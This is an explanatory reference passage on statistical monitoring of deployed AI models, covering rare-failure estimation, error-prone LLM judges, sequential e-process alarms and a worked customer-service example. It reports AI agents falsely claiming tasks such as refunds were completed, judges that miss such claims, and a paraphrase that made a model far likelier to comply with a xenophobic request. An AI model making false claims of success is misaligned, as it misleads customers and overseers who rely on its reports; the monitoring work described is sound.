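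Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated risk. The estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would comply with one request about spreading xenophobia rose from less than one in a million to 19% after a harmless-looking paraphrase. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to a whole topic. Angell and colleagues used the estimates for 30% of 7,725 paraphrases to predict the highest risks among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the paraphrases at random, so both groups probably included versions of the same request, which would have made the test easier than predicting risks for new requests.

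### Failures of kinds not yet seen

All the estimates so far, apart from OpenAI's threshold, require someone to define the failure first. The Good–Turing estimator, published in 1953, instead estimates the total probability of all the kinds of failure not yet seen. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations, because many kinds seen only once suggest that many others remain unseen. If 1,000 sessions contain 40 kinds of failure that each appeared once, the chance that the next session contains a new kind is about 4%.

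Developers who check this estimate repeatedly and stop when it looks good will tend to stop too early. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound that remains valid however often developers check it. The method works like a gambler betting that the probability of seeing a new kind of failure in a session is below some level, such as 10%. With the largest allowed bet, each session without a new kind increases the gambler's money by 10%, and each session with one reduces it by 90%. While the true probability is at least 10%, the game doesn't favour the gambler, who has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. A gain that large is therefore good evidence that the probability has fallen below 10%.

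If the betting started fresh, this would take 32 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure, close to the 30 given by the rule of three. The full method spreads the money over different bet sizes and starting times, because early testing usually finds many new failures and would ruin a gambler who bet everything at the start.

Li and colleagues tested the bound on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. A language model identified the failures, and software grouped them into 538 kinds. The bound stayed above the true probability from start to finish in 97.3% of 1,000 simulated rounds of testing, against a target of 95%. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%.

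This guarantee is modest for the amount of testing it requires. By the rule of three, a developer would need roughly 300,000 sessions without a new kind of failure to show that the chance of one was below 1 in 100,000. The test was also easier than real use because it resampled a fixed set of sessions. The reported initial failure probability of about 15% implies an average of 1.4 sessions per kind, so real users would probably keep producing kinds of failure that the dataset lacks. The result also depends on how broadly the developer defines a "kind". The bound ignores severity, so a new way to misname a file counts as much as a new way to delete a database.

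### From common failures to rare ones

Partial pooling can also estimate the rate of an unseen failure, using data on more common ones. It assumes that both have the same causes, so that the ratio between their rates is stable or forecasts for both have similar errors. This is plausible for two kinds of disallowed content that a model avoids through the same training, but much less so for a failure with its own cause, such as a new tool or an attack that works only with a particular phrase.

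In an example from Zhao and colleagues, human drivers had to take control 528 times during 51 months of Waymo road tests. That was enough data to estimate that the next takeover would come after about 7,000 to 8,000 miles. But a falling takeover rate doesn't show that fatal crashes are becoming rarer. Better software can make drivers less attentive, so they may fail to intervene when they need to. An update can also introduce a serious fault that doesn't affect common takeovers, and the trend wouldn't reveal that fault until it caused a failure.

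When a failure has never been observed, the data can barely test whether pooling is justified. Suppose a pooled prior estimates the failure's rate at 1 in 10 million turns and has the weight of 2.4 events, as implied by the earlier forecast errors. A million turns without the failure would lower the estimate by only 4%. Without pooling, the same million turns would only rule out rates above 3 per million, 30 times the pooled estimate. The data are compatible with both figures, and the difference between them comes entirely from the assumption of a common cause. A developer should report both. If 3 per million would be unacceptable, the developer needs evidence about that particular failure, for example from targeted tests or skewed sampling, before relying on the lower figure.

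## Watching a live stream with judges that make mistakes

When misbehaviour is rare, most of the turns that a judge flags can be harmless. Suppose 30 of every 100,000 turns contain misbehaviour. A judge that flags 90% of those turns (its sensitivity) catches 27 of them. If it also flags 0.05% of the harmless turns (its false-positive rate), it adds about 50 false flags. Only about a third of the 77 flags are then correct.

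A simple formula removes the error when both of the judge's error rates are known:

true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With the numbers above, it gives (0.00077 − 0.0005)/(0.9 − 0.0005), or 30 per 100,000. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the uncorrected rate is generally biased. It estimates both of the judge's error rates from a calibration set, a sample of replies that people and the judge have both labelled.

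For rare misbehaviour, the calibration set has to be very large. Suppose people label 2,000 random turns. The judge will wrongly flag about one of them, but that number could easily be zero or two by chance. The table shows how this affects the corrected rate, assuming the sensitivity is known. Rates are per 100,000 turns.

| False positives among 2,000 turns | Probability | Estimated false-positive rate | Corrected rate |
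|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 86 |
| 1 | 37% | 50 | 30 |
| 2 | 18% | 100 | −26 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 150 or more | −81 or lower |

The corrected rate is negative in about a quarter of samples. With 200,000 labelled turns, its standard error would be 5 or 6 per 100,000. But the people labelling those turns would find about 60 true cases themselves, and the raw rate from their labels would have a standard error of only 4 per 100,000.

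Labelling the flagged turns is far more efficient. A million turns produce about 770 flags. If people check a random 200 flags and confirm 70, the confirmed rate is 27 per 100,000 turns, with a standard error of about 3. Dividing by the sensitivity gives 30. Checking flags doesn't reveal the cases the judge misses, so the sensitivity has to come from known examples of the misbehaviour. Examples written by testers may be easier to recognise than real ones, which would make the sensitivity look too high.

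### Priors on the judge's errors

The Bayesian version treats the judge's error rates as unknown quantities with their own priors. Let θ be the true rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate:

- flags ~ Binomial(turns, θs + (1 − θ)f)
- confirmed flags ~ Binomial(flags checked, θs / (θs + (1 − θ)f))
- θ ~ the prior from the forecast, and s and f ~ beta distributions

The next table applies this model to the same example. The forecast has a mean of 20 per 100,000 and, based on earlier forecast errors, a weight of 2.4 events. The sensitivity is fixed at 90%, and the prior for the false-positive rate is flat.

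| Evidence | Posterior mean, per 100,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 20 | 3 to 52 |
| Plus a million judged turns and 2,000 random human labels | 20 | 3 to 49 |
| Plus human labels for 200 flagged turns | 29 | 24 to 36 |

The million judged turns barely change the forecast, because 77 flags per 100,000 turns could result from many true cases or many false positives. The 200 labels on flagged turns remove most of that uncertainty. If the sensitivity were estimated from a test in which the judge caught 27 of 30 known cases, the last interval would widen to roughly 23 to 38.

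The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* proposes a more general model of this kind. The model uses Bayesian regression to estimate an evaluation's result and the judge's biases together, with separate terms for effects such as whether the grader is a language model or a person. This is useful because judges' errors are not all random. Some studies have found that language model judges favour longer answers and answers from models in their own family.

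That kind of bias also makes it risky to reuse a calibration set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators who compare two models to check whether the judge is equally accurate on both, and warns against using one calibration for both if it is not. OpenAI applied the same judge to simulated and real replies, but a judge with fixed instructions can still make different errors when a new model writes in a different style.

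*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) also estimates the failure rate and both error rates together. The method uses the human labels to calculate a 75% credible interval for each error rate, starting from flat priors, and then allows only values inside those intervals. On tests of toxic comments and unsafe replies, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Grouping the replies by the judge's confidence and fitting each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%.

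Their analysis also shows that a small mistake in the assumed false-positive rate biases the result (1 − θ)/θ times as much as an equal mistake in the sensitivity. At 30 cases per 100,000 (θ = 0.0003), that ratio is more than 3,000.

### Testing whether failures are below a limit

Sometimes a developer only needs to show that a failure rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert a limit on true failures into a limit on flags:

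flag limit = false-positive rate + (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × failure limit

They then lower the flag limit to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. The system passes only if its flag rate is below the lowered limit, which keeps the probability of passing an unsafe system near a chosen level, such as 5%.

For the judge in the example, a limit of 50 true cases per 100,000 corresponds to a limit of about 95 flags. Estimating the false-positive rate from 2,000 human labels means subtracting about 82 flags for uncertainty, which lowers the limit to 13 (calculated from the published formula). A system with no true cases would still produce about 50 false flags, so no system could realistically pass.

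Feng and colleagues also derive when a judge gives a more powerful test than the human labels alone. If failures are rare and the true rate is close to the limit, a judge with 90% sensitivity needs a false-positive rate below about 0.7 times the failure rate (also a calculation). At 30 failures per 100,000, the judge can produce at most about 22 false flags. The judge in the example produces 50, so the developer would do better to use only the random human labels.

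Feng and colleagues experimented with much more common failures, with limits such as 25%. Good judges clearly helped in those experiments, although no practical method matched a test given the judge's true error rates. The researchers acknowledge that their normal approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures.

### Correcting many judge labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered estimation corrects the judge's average without modelling its two error rates. It labels a random sample by hand, measures how far the judge's labels are from the human ones, and applies the difference to the judge's average over all the other turns:

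estimate = η × (judge's average on unlabelled turns) + average of (human label − η × judge's label) on labelled turns

The number η sets how much the estimate relies on the judge, and with η = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels. The estimate is unbiased for any η, however bad the judge is, as long as the labelled turns are a random sample and η was chosen without looking at them. A better judge makes the estimate more precise.

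How much this helps depends on how common the failure is. Suppose that 20% of replies fail, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. Adding the judge to 2,000 human labels reduces the standard error from 0.9 to 0.5 percentage points, the same reduction as tripling the number of human labels would give.

For the failure that occurs 30 times per 100,000 turns, the human labels alone give a standard error of 39 per 100,000. With η = 1, the judge increases it to 51, because false flags outnumber true cases. The best value of η, about 0.35, reduces it to 32, still more than the rate itself. Prediction-powered estimation is therefore a good choice for common problems such as wrong answers, but for rare ones people need to label the flagged turns. (All these figures were calculated for this reference.)

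### Why daily checks raise false alarms

So far, the monitors have analysed their data once, but in practice they look every day, and each look adds another chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the monitors fix the sample size in advance and test once. Five equally spaced looks at accumulating, normally distributed data raise it to about 14%, and 20 looks raise it to about 25%. With unlimited looks, a false alarm is eventually certain.

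Vaccine safety researchers faced the same problem earlier. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink compares counts of possible side effects with expected counts as new data arrive. It has used sequential tests that limit the chance of a false alarm across the whole series of checks.

An e-process does this without fixing the number of checks. As in the method that bounded the chance of new kinds of failure, a gambler starts with one unit of money and makes bets that would not make money on average if the system were behaving acceptably.

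In an invented example, a rate of up to 10 events per 100,000 turns is acceptable, and the monitors want to detect a rise to 30. They check 20,000 turns a day, so they expect two events a day at the acceptable rate and six at the higher rate. Each day they multiply the gambler's money by the probability of that day's count at the higher rate, divided by its probability at the acceptable rate. For y events, this likelihood ratio is 3^y × e^(−4).

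| Day | Events | Multiplier | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 6 | 13.4 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 43.6 |

If the monitors raise an alarm when the money reaches 20, this stream triggers it on the fourth day. If the system is behaving acceptably, then by Ville's inequality the probability that the money ever reaches c is at most 1/c. A gambler who stops on reaching 20 can't finish with more than the original unit on average, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the monitors check. Like the gamma update, the example assumes independent events.

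*Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) simulates this kind of monitoring with coin tosses. Each run tested a fair coin after every toss, up to 500 tosses, and stopped at the first alarm. Across 10,000 runs, a likelihood ratio that compared the fair coin with a fixed 65% chance of heads gave false alarms in 4.2% of runs. Comparing the fair coin instead with whichever chance of heads best fitted the tosses so far raised that to 22.5%. A monitoring team makes the same mistake if it decides what size of rise to test for after seeing the data.

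The protection makes detection slower. When the coin had a 65% chance of heads, the median time to an alarm was about 50 tosses. A single test planned in advance would have had an even chance of detecting the bias after about 30 tosses (calculated for this reference).

A badly chosen alternative can also keep the e-process from detecting a real change. Polson and colleagues tossed a coin with a 55% chance of heads but bet on 80%, and none of their 500 runs raised an alarm within 300 tosses. In the example with 20,000 turns a day, the gambler's money tends to shrink if the true rate is below about 18 per 100,000, so a rise from 10 to 15 would probably go unnoticed. Averaging the money over bets on several possible rates avoids relying on one guess and keeps the guarantee.

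### Combining the two methods

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine prediction-powered estimates with limits that remain valid under repeated checks. Before release, they calculate an upper limit for the normal error rate. After release, they calculate a lower limit for the average error rate so far. An alarm follows when

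lower limit after release > upper limit before release + tolerance.

The method builds on *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), which used only true labels and aimed to ignore changes in use that did not make the model perform worse.

In one test, a small language model answered questions, and each step supplied one human-labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones. The questions became harder at step 200, and the average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 using human labels alone. The alarm came earlier with a better judge, on average at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with a much smaller model. False alarms stayed below the 15% target.

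The gain over human labels alone was therefore modest, and both methods took more than 200 steps to react. Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period since release. After 300 good days, 30 bad ones raise that average by only one-eleventh of the true increase. A team that wants to notice sudden changes should also track a recent period separately, with its own limit on false alarms.

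### Does a Bayesian posterior need a correction?

Many Bayesians say that repeated looks require no correction. The posterior depends only on the prior and the data, so it is the same whether the monitors looked once or a hundred times. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) proves a version of this for tests of website changes. If an analyst stops when the posterior odds in favour of an effect are K to 1, the probability that the discovery is false is 1/(K + 1), whatever the stopping rule. This holds as long as the rule uses only data collected so far and the analyst includes all of that data.

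This guarantee is an average over the prior, so it fails if the prior is wrong. Suppose a developer gives even odds that a new release has tripled the rate of some misbehaviour, and raises an alarm when the posterior probability reaches 95%. This requires a likelihood ratio of 19, which a normal release reaches at most 5.3% of the time, by Ville's inequality. But if only 50 of 1,000 releases are bad, up to 50 of the 950 normal ones could also raise an alarm. Up to half of the alarms could be false, even though the developer calculated a probability of at least 95% that each of those releases was bad. With the correct prior odds of 1 to 19, an alarm would require a likelihood ratio of 361, and at most about three normal releases would reach it.

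*Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) notes that some Bayesian tests limit false positives even when the data are checked repeatedly, notably when the hypothesis being tested is a single fixed value. The likelihood ratio in the betting example has this property, but a posterior probability that a rate exceeds some limit generally does not.

The three-week example at the start used such a rule, which was to investigate when the posterior probability of a rate above 3 per 100,000 passes 90%. Suppose the true rate is exactly 3 per 100,000, so any alarm is false, and the developer checks 100,000 turns a week for four weeks. The false-alarm rates for this case are exact calculations made for this reference.

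| Prior, with the weight of 4 events | False alarm within four weeks |
|---|---|
| Mean of 2 per 100,000 | 2% |
| Mean of 4 per 100,000 | 18% |

With either prior, a false alarm becomes certain if the weekly checks continue indefinitely. A Bayesian could reply that a true rate of exactly 3 is artificial, and that investigating a system so close to the limit does little harm. That is fair for a team's own decisions, but outsiders have the same reason as in clinical trials to prefer a limit that doesn't depend on the developer's prior. A team can use the same counts for both methods, with an e-process to determine when to raise the alarm and the posterior to give the best estimate of how bad the problem is.

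### Has the system changed, or the judge?

An alarm that controls false positives still can't show whether the system got worse or the judge changed. Judges are usually commercial models, and their suppliers can update them without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with an anchor set, a fixed collection of replies that people have already scored. The system's behaviour can't affect these replies, so if the judge starts scoring them differently, the judge has changed.

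The method runs two groups of e-processes side by side:

- The main group looks for a fall in the quality of new replies. A cheap judge scores every reply and an expensive judge scores a sample, which corrects the cheap judge's scores. Each combination of topic and quality measure has its own e-process.
- The anchor group looks for a change in the gap between the expensive judge's scores and the human scores. After every few new replies, the expensive judge scores one randomly chosen anchor again.

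Li found that each topic needed its own e-process, because a single process pooling all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one of them.

A changed judge can set off both alarms, and the main one may come first. Li therefore adds a guard window, a fixed number of further replies after a main alarm. If an anchor alarm occurs before the window ends, the monitors attribute the change to the judge. Otherwise, they attribute it to the system.

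Li tested this on scored assistant replies and on summaries of forum posts. Each test stream had 1,200 items, with a change after item 300, and Li ran each condition 60 times. The standard setup had 200 anchors and scored one of them after every five new items.

One test replaced the expensive judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gives slightly higher scores. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs on assistant replies and in 50 of 60 on summaries, and never attributed it to the system. This was an easy test of attribution, because the main alarm responds only to falling scores, and a judge that gives higher scores can't trigger it. On assistant replies, the method took a median of about 500 items, or roughly 100 scored anchors, to detect the change.

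Giving the same judge a stricter prompt was a harder test, because it lowered most scores and made the system look worse. The table shows how often the method wrongly identified the system as the only cause.

| Guard window, in items | Assistant replies, errors in 120 runs | Summaries, errors in 120 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29 | 5 |
| 150 | 18 | 1 |
| 300 | 10 | 0 |

A longer window allows more time to detect a change in the judge from the anchors, but it delays the response to a real decline. The anchor group also needs enough data. In a test with a simulated change in the judge, Li used only 50 anchors and scored one after every 20 items. The main alarm then usually went off first, and on assistant replies the method attributed the change to the system in 48 of the 60 runs where only the judge had changed.

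In half of the 120 runs in the table, the system had become worse as well. The method still counts "judge" as the correct answer in those runs, because the main alarm is unreliable once the judge has changed. It also attributes any later main alarm to the judge. After an anchor alarm, a team should therefore measure the judge's errors again and recheck the recent replies, since the change in the judge may hide a real decline in the system.

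Li compared the anchor e-process with a common alternative, which runs a 5% test on a moving window of recent anchor scores after each new score. The moving-window test raised false alarms in 75% of streams of assistant replies where nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the e-process. A traditional change detector with a carefully set threshold also kept false alarms low, at 8%, but detected the switch to the more generous judge in only 8% of runs.

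These experiments used quality scores, where a changed judge shifts the average on almost any set of replies. For rare misbehaviour, most anchors would have to be borderline cases, such as earlier false positives and true cases that the judge only just caught. With 200 ordinary harmless anchors, a doubling of the judge's false-positive rate from 50 to 100 per 100,000 would raise the expected number of flags only from about 0.1 to 0.2. Borderline anchors would reveal that the judge had changed, but not how much its overall error rate had changed.

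### Choosing which replies to label after an update

After updating a model, a developer may want to know whether it is better, worse or about the same. Labelling can stop as soon as the answer is clear, so the choice of which replies to label first affects how much labelling is needed. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, propose SOLD, a method that uses a judge to help make this choice.

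For each prompt, the outcome is 1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. The judge supplies probabilities for the three outcomes, and from these SOLD calculates a predicted outcome, m, for each prompt. It then draws prompts at random, with some more likely to be drawn than others, and asks a person to label each one. Each label gives an estimate of the average change:

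estimate = average prediction + (human label − m) / r

Here r is how likely the prompt was to be drawn, relative to uniform sampling. Dividing by r prevents the choice of prompts from biasing the result. Four e-processes use these estimates to decide whether the change is above or below the tolerance in each direction. The probability of a wrong decision stays below a chosen level no matter when labelling stops.

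Zhou and colleagues show that labelling the prompts on which the judge is least certain can be a poor choice when labelling stops early. This is the usual advice, known as Neyman allocation, because it minimises the variance of the estimate. Suppose the judge gives a 99% probability that only the new version is correct. The prediction is close to 1, so a label of −1 would be nearly 2 below it. Neyman allocation rarely draws such a prompt, so r is small and that label would produce a very large negative estimate. The gambler must be able to survive that outcome, so every bet has to stay small and evidence accumulates slowly, even if no such label ever appears.

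SOLD therefore sets a minimum chance of drawing each prompt, proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the prediction. The table shows how many labels other designs needed for each label SOLD needed. The simulation results are averages over 40 settings, and the test on multiple-choice questions used Claude Opus 5.5 to judge four real model updates.

| How the method chose prompts | Simulations | Multiple-choice questions |
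|---|---|---|
| Uniformly, with the judge's correction | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Half uniformly, half by Neyman allocation | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Uniformly, without the judge | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Neyman allocation | 6.5 | 9.5 |

In the hardest simulations, Neyman allocation needed more labels as the judge improved, from 1,426 at 93.3% accuracy to 2,743 at 99.9%. No method made a wrong decision in 28,800 runs on real data, although many of the updates in those runs were clearly on one side of the tolerance.

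Uniform sampling with correction of the judge's labels came fairly close to SOLD and is much simpler, so it is a sensible default for a small team. The judge also has to be accurate. Zhou and colleagues cite a proof that correcting a judge's labels saves at most half of the human labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation.

The tolerances in these tests were between 2 and 10 percentage points of accuracy, but a rise in misbehaviour from 30 to 60 per 100,000 turns is only 0.03 points. For a failure that rare, the judge would confidently rate almost every turn as harmless, and any of those turns could be a missed case. A guarantee that covers missed cases would therefore require people to label a very large number of those turns. No choice of prompts could avoid this unless something other than the judge's verdict indicated where missed cases were likely.

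## Designing the monitoring of a deployed model

In a monitoring design, a team decides before release what it will count, how it will estimate the rates and which results it will act on. The example here is an invented customer-service agent for an online shop. It answers questions, changes orders and issues refunds in 500,000 conversations a week. Its developers worry most about false claims of success, such as the agent telling a customer that a refund is on its way when it never issued one.

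| Step | The shop's choice |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose behaviours and groups | False claims of success, counted separately in refund conversations and in all others; any leak of another customer's data |
| 2. Record the expectation before release | 20 false claims per 100,000 refund conversations and 10 per 100,000 others, each with the weight of 3 events |
| 3. Sample and label | Each week a judge screens 25,000 conversations from each group, and people check every flag |
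| 4. Update | Reduce the weight of old counts by 20% a week, and by 75% when a new model version arrives |
| 5. Check for conflict | Question the expectation if a count this high had a probability below 5% |
| 6. Act | Investigate if the rate probably exceeds a limit of 40, with "probably" set by costs; after any leak, switch off access to customer records |

On the first step, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim about reliability means little without a definition of failure and a description of the conditions of use. They also stress recording the amount of use, so the shop logs the number of conversations in each group as carefully as it logs failures.

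The shop gives its forecast the weight of 3 events because, in OpenAI's record, a forecast carried as much information as two or three observed events. For refund conversations, this weight gives a 95% interval of 4 to 48 per 100,000, a wide range that reflects how little the shop knows about the rate. The judge catches 80% of known cases, so 25,000 screened conversations count as 20,000 in the update.

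### Where to spend the labels

People's reading time is usually scarce, and a team has to divide it between behaviours. Suppose each label costs the same and checks for one behaviour, and the team wants to minimise the total of severity² × variance over all the estimated rates. It should then give each behaviour labels in proportion to

severity × √(expected rate).

A failure that is 100 times rarer than another gets the same number of labels if it is ten times as serious, and ten times as many if it is 100 times as serious. The formula needs at least a rough expected rate, so targeted tests are a better use of time for failures that nobody has seen.

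When monitoring a single behaviour, the team can label suspicious cases more often than others. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied false claims of success on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. A detector based on word frequencies, which needed little compute, flagged 10% of the agents' runs and found 72% of the false successes. Half of its flags were correct. With the same number of flags, the strongest language-model judge found only 13% of the false successes, compared with the 10% expected from random flagging. Judges tended to accept runs that ended with a confident claim of completion.

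These figures imply a failure rate of about 6.9% overall, 50% among flagged runs and 2.2% among the rest. The next table, calculated for this reference, compares ways of dividing 1,000 human labels.

| Division of labels | Failures found | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | about 69 | 0.80 points |
| 276 flagged, 724 unflagged | about 154 | 0.57 points |
| 500 flagged, 500 unflagged | about 261 | 0.63 points |
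| All flagged | about 500 | no valid estimate |

The second division gives the most precise estimate, about as precise as one from labelling 2,000 random runs. The last finds the most failures to learn from, but it misses every failure the detector missed, and a team that counted only confirmed flags would estimate the rate at 5%. An even split is a good compromise if the team also wants examples to study.

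However the team divides the sample, it must then weight each labelled conversation by 1 divided by its chance of selection. Refund conversations make up a tenth of the shop's traffic but half of its sample. In a week with 11 false claims in refund conversations and 2 in the others, the raw rates are 55 and 10 per 100,000. Merging the samples without weights gives 32.5, but the correct overall rate is 0.1 × 55 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.5.

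### Following a rate that changes

The ordinary gamma update assumes that the rate never changes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists many places where a change can start, including the prompts, the model, its tools, the documents it retrieves and the way users react to it. The simplest remedy is to discount old counts by a factor d in every period:

a = d·a + y, b = d·b + n

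As before, y is the number of new events and n is the new amount of use. Last week's evidence counts d times as much as this week's, evidence from the week before that counts d² times as much, and so on, so the memory lasts about 1/(1 − d) periods. The factor d depends on the length of the period, so a weekly factor of 0.8 corresponds to a daily factor of about 0.97.

A shorter memory detects changes sooner but makes the estimate noisier. The table assumes the shop's 4 expected events a week at a rate of 20 per 100,000, after the original prior has faded.

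| Weekly discount factor | Memory | Standard error of the estimate, per 100,000 | Weeks to reflect half of a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 weeks | 5.8 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5 weeks | 3.3 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 20 weeks | 1.6 | 14 |

A random-walk model describes the change explicitly:

log(this week's rate) = log(last week's rate) + change, where change ~ Normal(0, q²)

An analyst can estimate q from the data, and can pool it across behaviours if each has few events. For the shop, a discount factor of 0.8 corresponds to a q of roughly 0.11, or typical changes of 11% a week. But for a behaviour with 400 events a week, the same q corresponds to a discount factor of only about 0.15, because one week's count is more precise than last week's estimate. A single discount factor for all behaviours therefore makes the estimates for common ones react too slowly.

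Both methods suit gradual drift, but a new model version can change a rate overnight. Pan and colleagues recommend treating every update as a repair that the developer must test again, since evidence about the old configuration may no longer hold. Discarding the old record would waste information, though, because the previous model's rates predicted GPT-5.4's about as well as OpenAI's simulation did. The shop keeps a quarter of the record, which after four weeks counts as 3.7 events. This amounts to expecting rates to differ by a factor of about 1.6 between versions. For common behaviours, a quarter of the record could still count as hundreds of events, so capping the number of events is safer than keeping a fixed fraction.

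The estimate should change as the rate changes, but the standard for acceptable behaviour should not change with it. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested robot monitors that adjusted their own alarm thresholds during use. A monitor that adjusted its threshold after every episode flagged only 29% of failing episodes, because adjusting to failures made later ones look normal. Adjusting the threshold only after successful episodes raised this to 94%. The shop's limit of 40 per 100,000 therefore stays fixed unless someone makes a documented decision to change it.

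### Eight weeks of refund conversations

The table shows false claims of success in refund conversations, with all rates given per 100,000. The true rate is 20 for version 1 and 60 for version 2, which the shop releases at the start of week 5. The team sees only the counts. The last column uses the estimate with discounting and resets.

| Week | Version | Events | Raw rate | No discounting | Discounting only | Discounting and resets | Probability that the rate exceeds 40 |
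|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 25 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 4% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 20 | under 1% |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | under 1% |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 30 | 22 | 23 | 23 | under 1% |
| 5 | 2 | 11 | 55 | 28 | 32 | 41 | 49% |
| 6 | 2 | 13 | 65 | 33 | 40 | 51 | 85% |
| 7 | 1 | 5 | 25 | 32 | 37 | 24 | 2% |
| 8 | 1 | 3 | 15 | 30 | 32 | 21 | under 1% |

At the end of week 5, the team starts an investigation. During week 6, it finds that version 2 misreads an error message from the refund tool. At the end of that week, it restores version 1 and that version's saved counts, discounted for the weeks that have passed. The estimate therefore returns to normal at once, while the undiscounted estimate is too low during the fault and too high after it.

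The conflict check is slower. Under the reduced record, the probability of 11 or more events in week 5 was about 5%, which is borderline, and the probability of 24 or more over two weeks was about 2%. By the end of week 6, the team has good reason to discount the old record further, for example with a robust mixture prior, and to rely mainly on version 2's own rate of 60.

The overall rate would have hidden most of this. The other conversations produced 2 false claims in each of weeks 4 and 5, so the shop's reweighted total rose only from 12 to 14.5 per 100,000.

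### Setting the alarm from its costs

Let P be the posterior probability that the rate is above the limit. If the team investigates, the expected waste is (1 − P) × the cost of a false alarm. If it waits a week, the expected loss is P × the cost of a week's delay. Investigating is the cheaper choice when

P > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a week's delay).

The shop estimates that a needless investigation costs $10,000 and that a week of undetected trouble costs $20,000, so it investigates when P exceeds one third. With discounting and resets, P reaches 49% in week 5 and triggers the alarm. With discounting alone, P is 11% in week 5 and 49% in week 6, so the alarm comes a week later. Without discounting, P is 10% in week 6 and there is no alarm.

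More serious failures justify lower thresholds. If a week's delay cost $190,000, the threshold would be 5%, and the 4% in week 1 would almost have triggered a false alarm. A team that finds this risk of false alarms intolerable should label more conversations instead of raising the threshold, because more data would separate good weeks from bad ones.

The rule is only a starting point. It doesn't account for the chance that next week's data will easily settle the matter, and it treats a rate just above the limit as if it were as bad as one far above it. A firm cap on false alarms would still need an e-process.

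### Testing the design before launch

Once the team has written its alarm rule as code, it can test the rule on simulated data. It draws eight weeks of counts at the expected rate, includes a harmless version change in week 5, and records whether an alarm occurs. After 10,000 repetitions, the share of runs with an alarm is the false-alarm rate. Repeating this with a real increase in week 5 gives the distribution of detection delays.

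The Poisson distribution gives approximate answers for a design this simple, without simulation. The false-alarm rate over eight weeks is about 2%. The next table, also calculated for this reference, shows the probability of an alarm after the release of version 2.

| Version 2's true rate | Within one week, with reset | Within two weeks, with reset | Within one week, no reset | Within two weeks, no reset |
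|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (no change) | under 1% | about 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 40 | 25% | 45% | 2% | 7% |
| 60 | 70% | 95% | 15% | 55% |

With the reset, the shop would detect a tripled rate much sooner but get slightly more false alarms. More than half the time, a doubled rate would go unnoticed for two weeks. If the shop finds that unacceptable, it can work out before launch how many more conversations it would need to screen to catch it sooner.

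The artificial data should also contain the problems that the formulas leave out. If failures came in pairs, perhaps because one faulty tool response affected two conversations, the probability of ten or more failures in a normal week would rise from 0.8% to 5%. Labels can also arrive late, and a two-week wait for them adds two weeks to every delay. Several changes can also happen at once. In the robot tests, *Streaming Failure Forecasting* kept the false alarm rate on successful episodes at 8% to 9% in most conditions, but the rate rose to between 19% and 37% when several kinds of change combined.

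### When the system changes the outcomes

When a deployed model issues warnings, people act on them and change the outcomes used to evaluate the model. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, without early treatment. Doctors treat all 100 early and prevent half of the cases. Because 20 patients develop sepsis, the share of correct warnings appears to be 20% instead of 40%. An analyst who ignored the treatment would conclude that the model had become worse, and retraining on these outcomes would teach the model to underestimate the risk of sepsis in similar patients.

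A developer's reported figures can overstate how well a model performs once deployed. A 2021 study by Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan examined a sepsis model that the software company Epic supplied to hundreds of hospitals. When the researchers compared patients who developed sepsis with patients who did not, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score in 63% of pairs, while Epic had reported 76% to 83%. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

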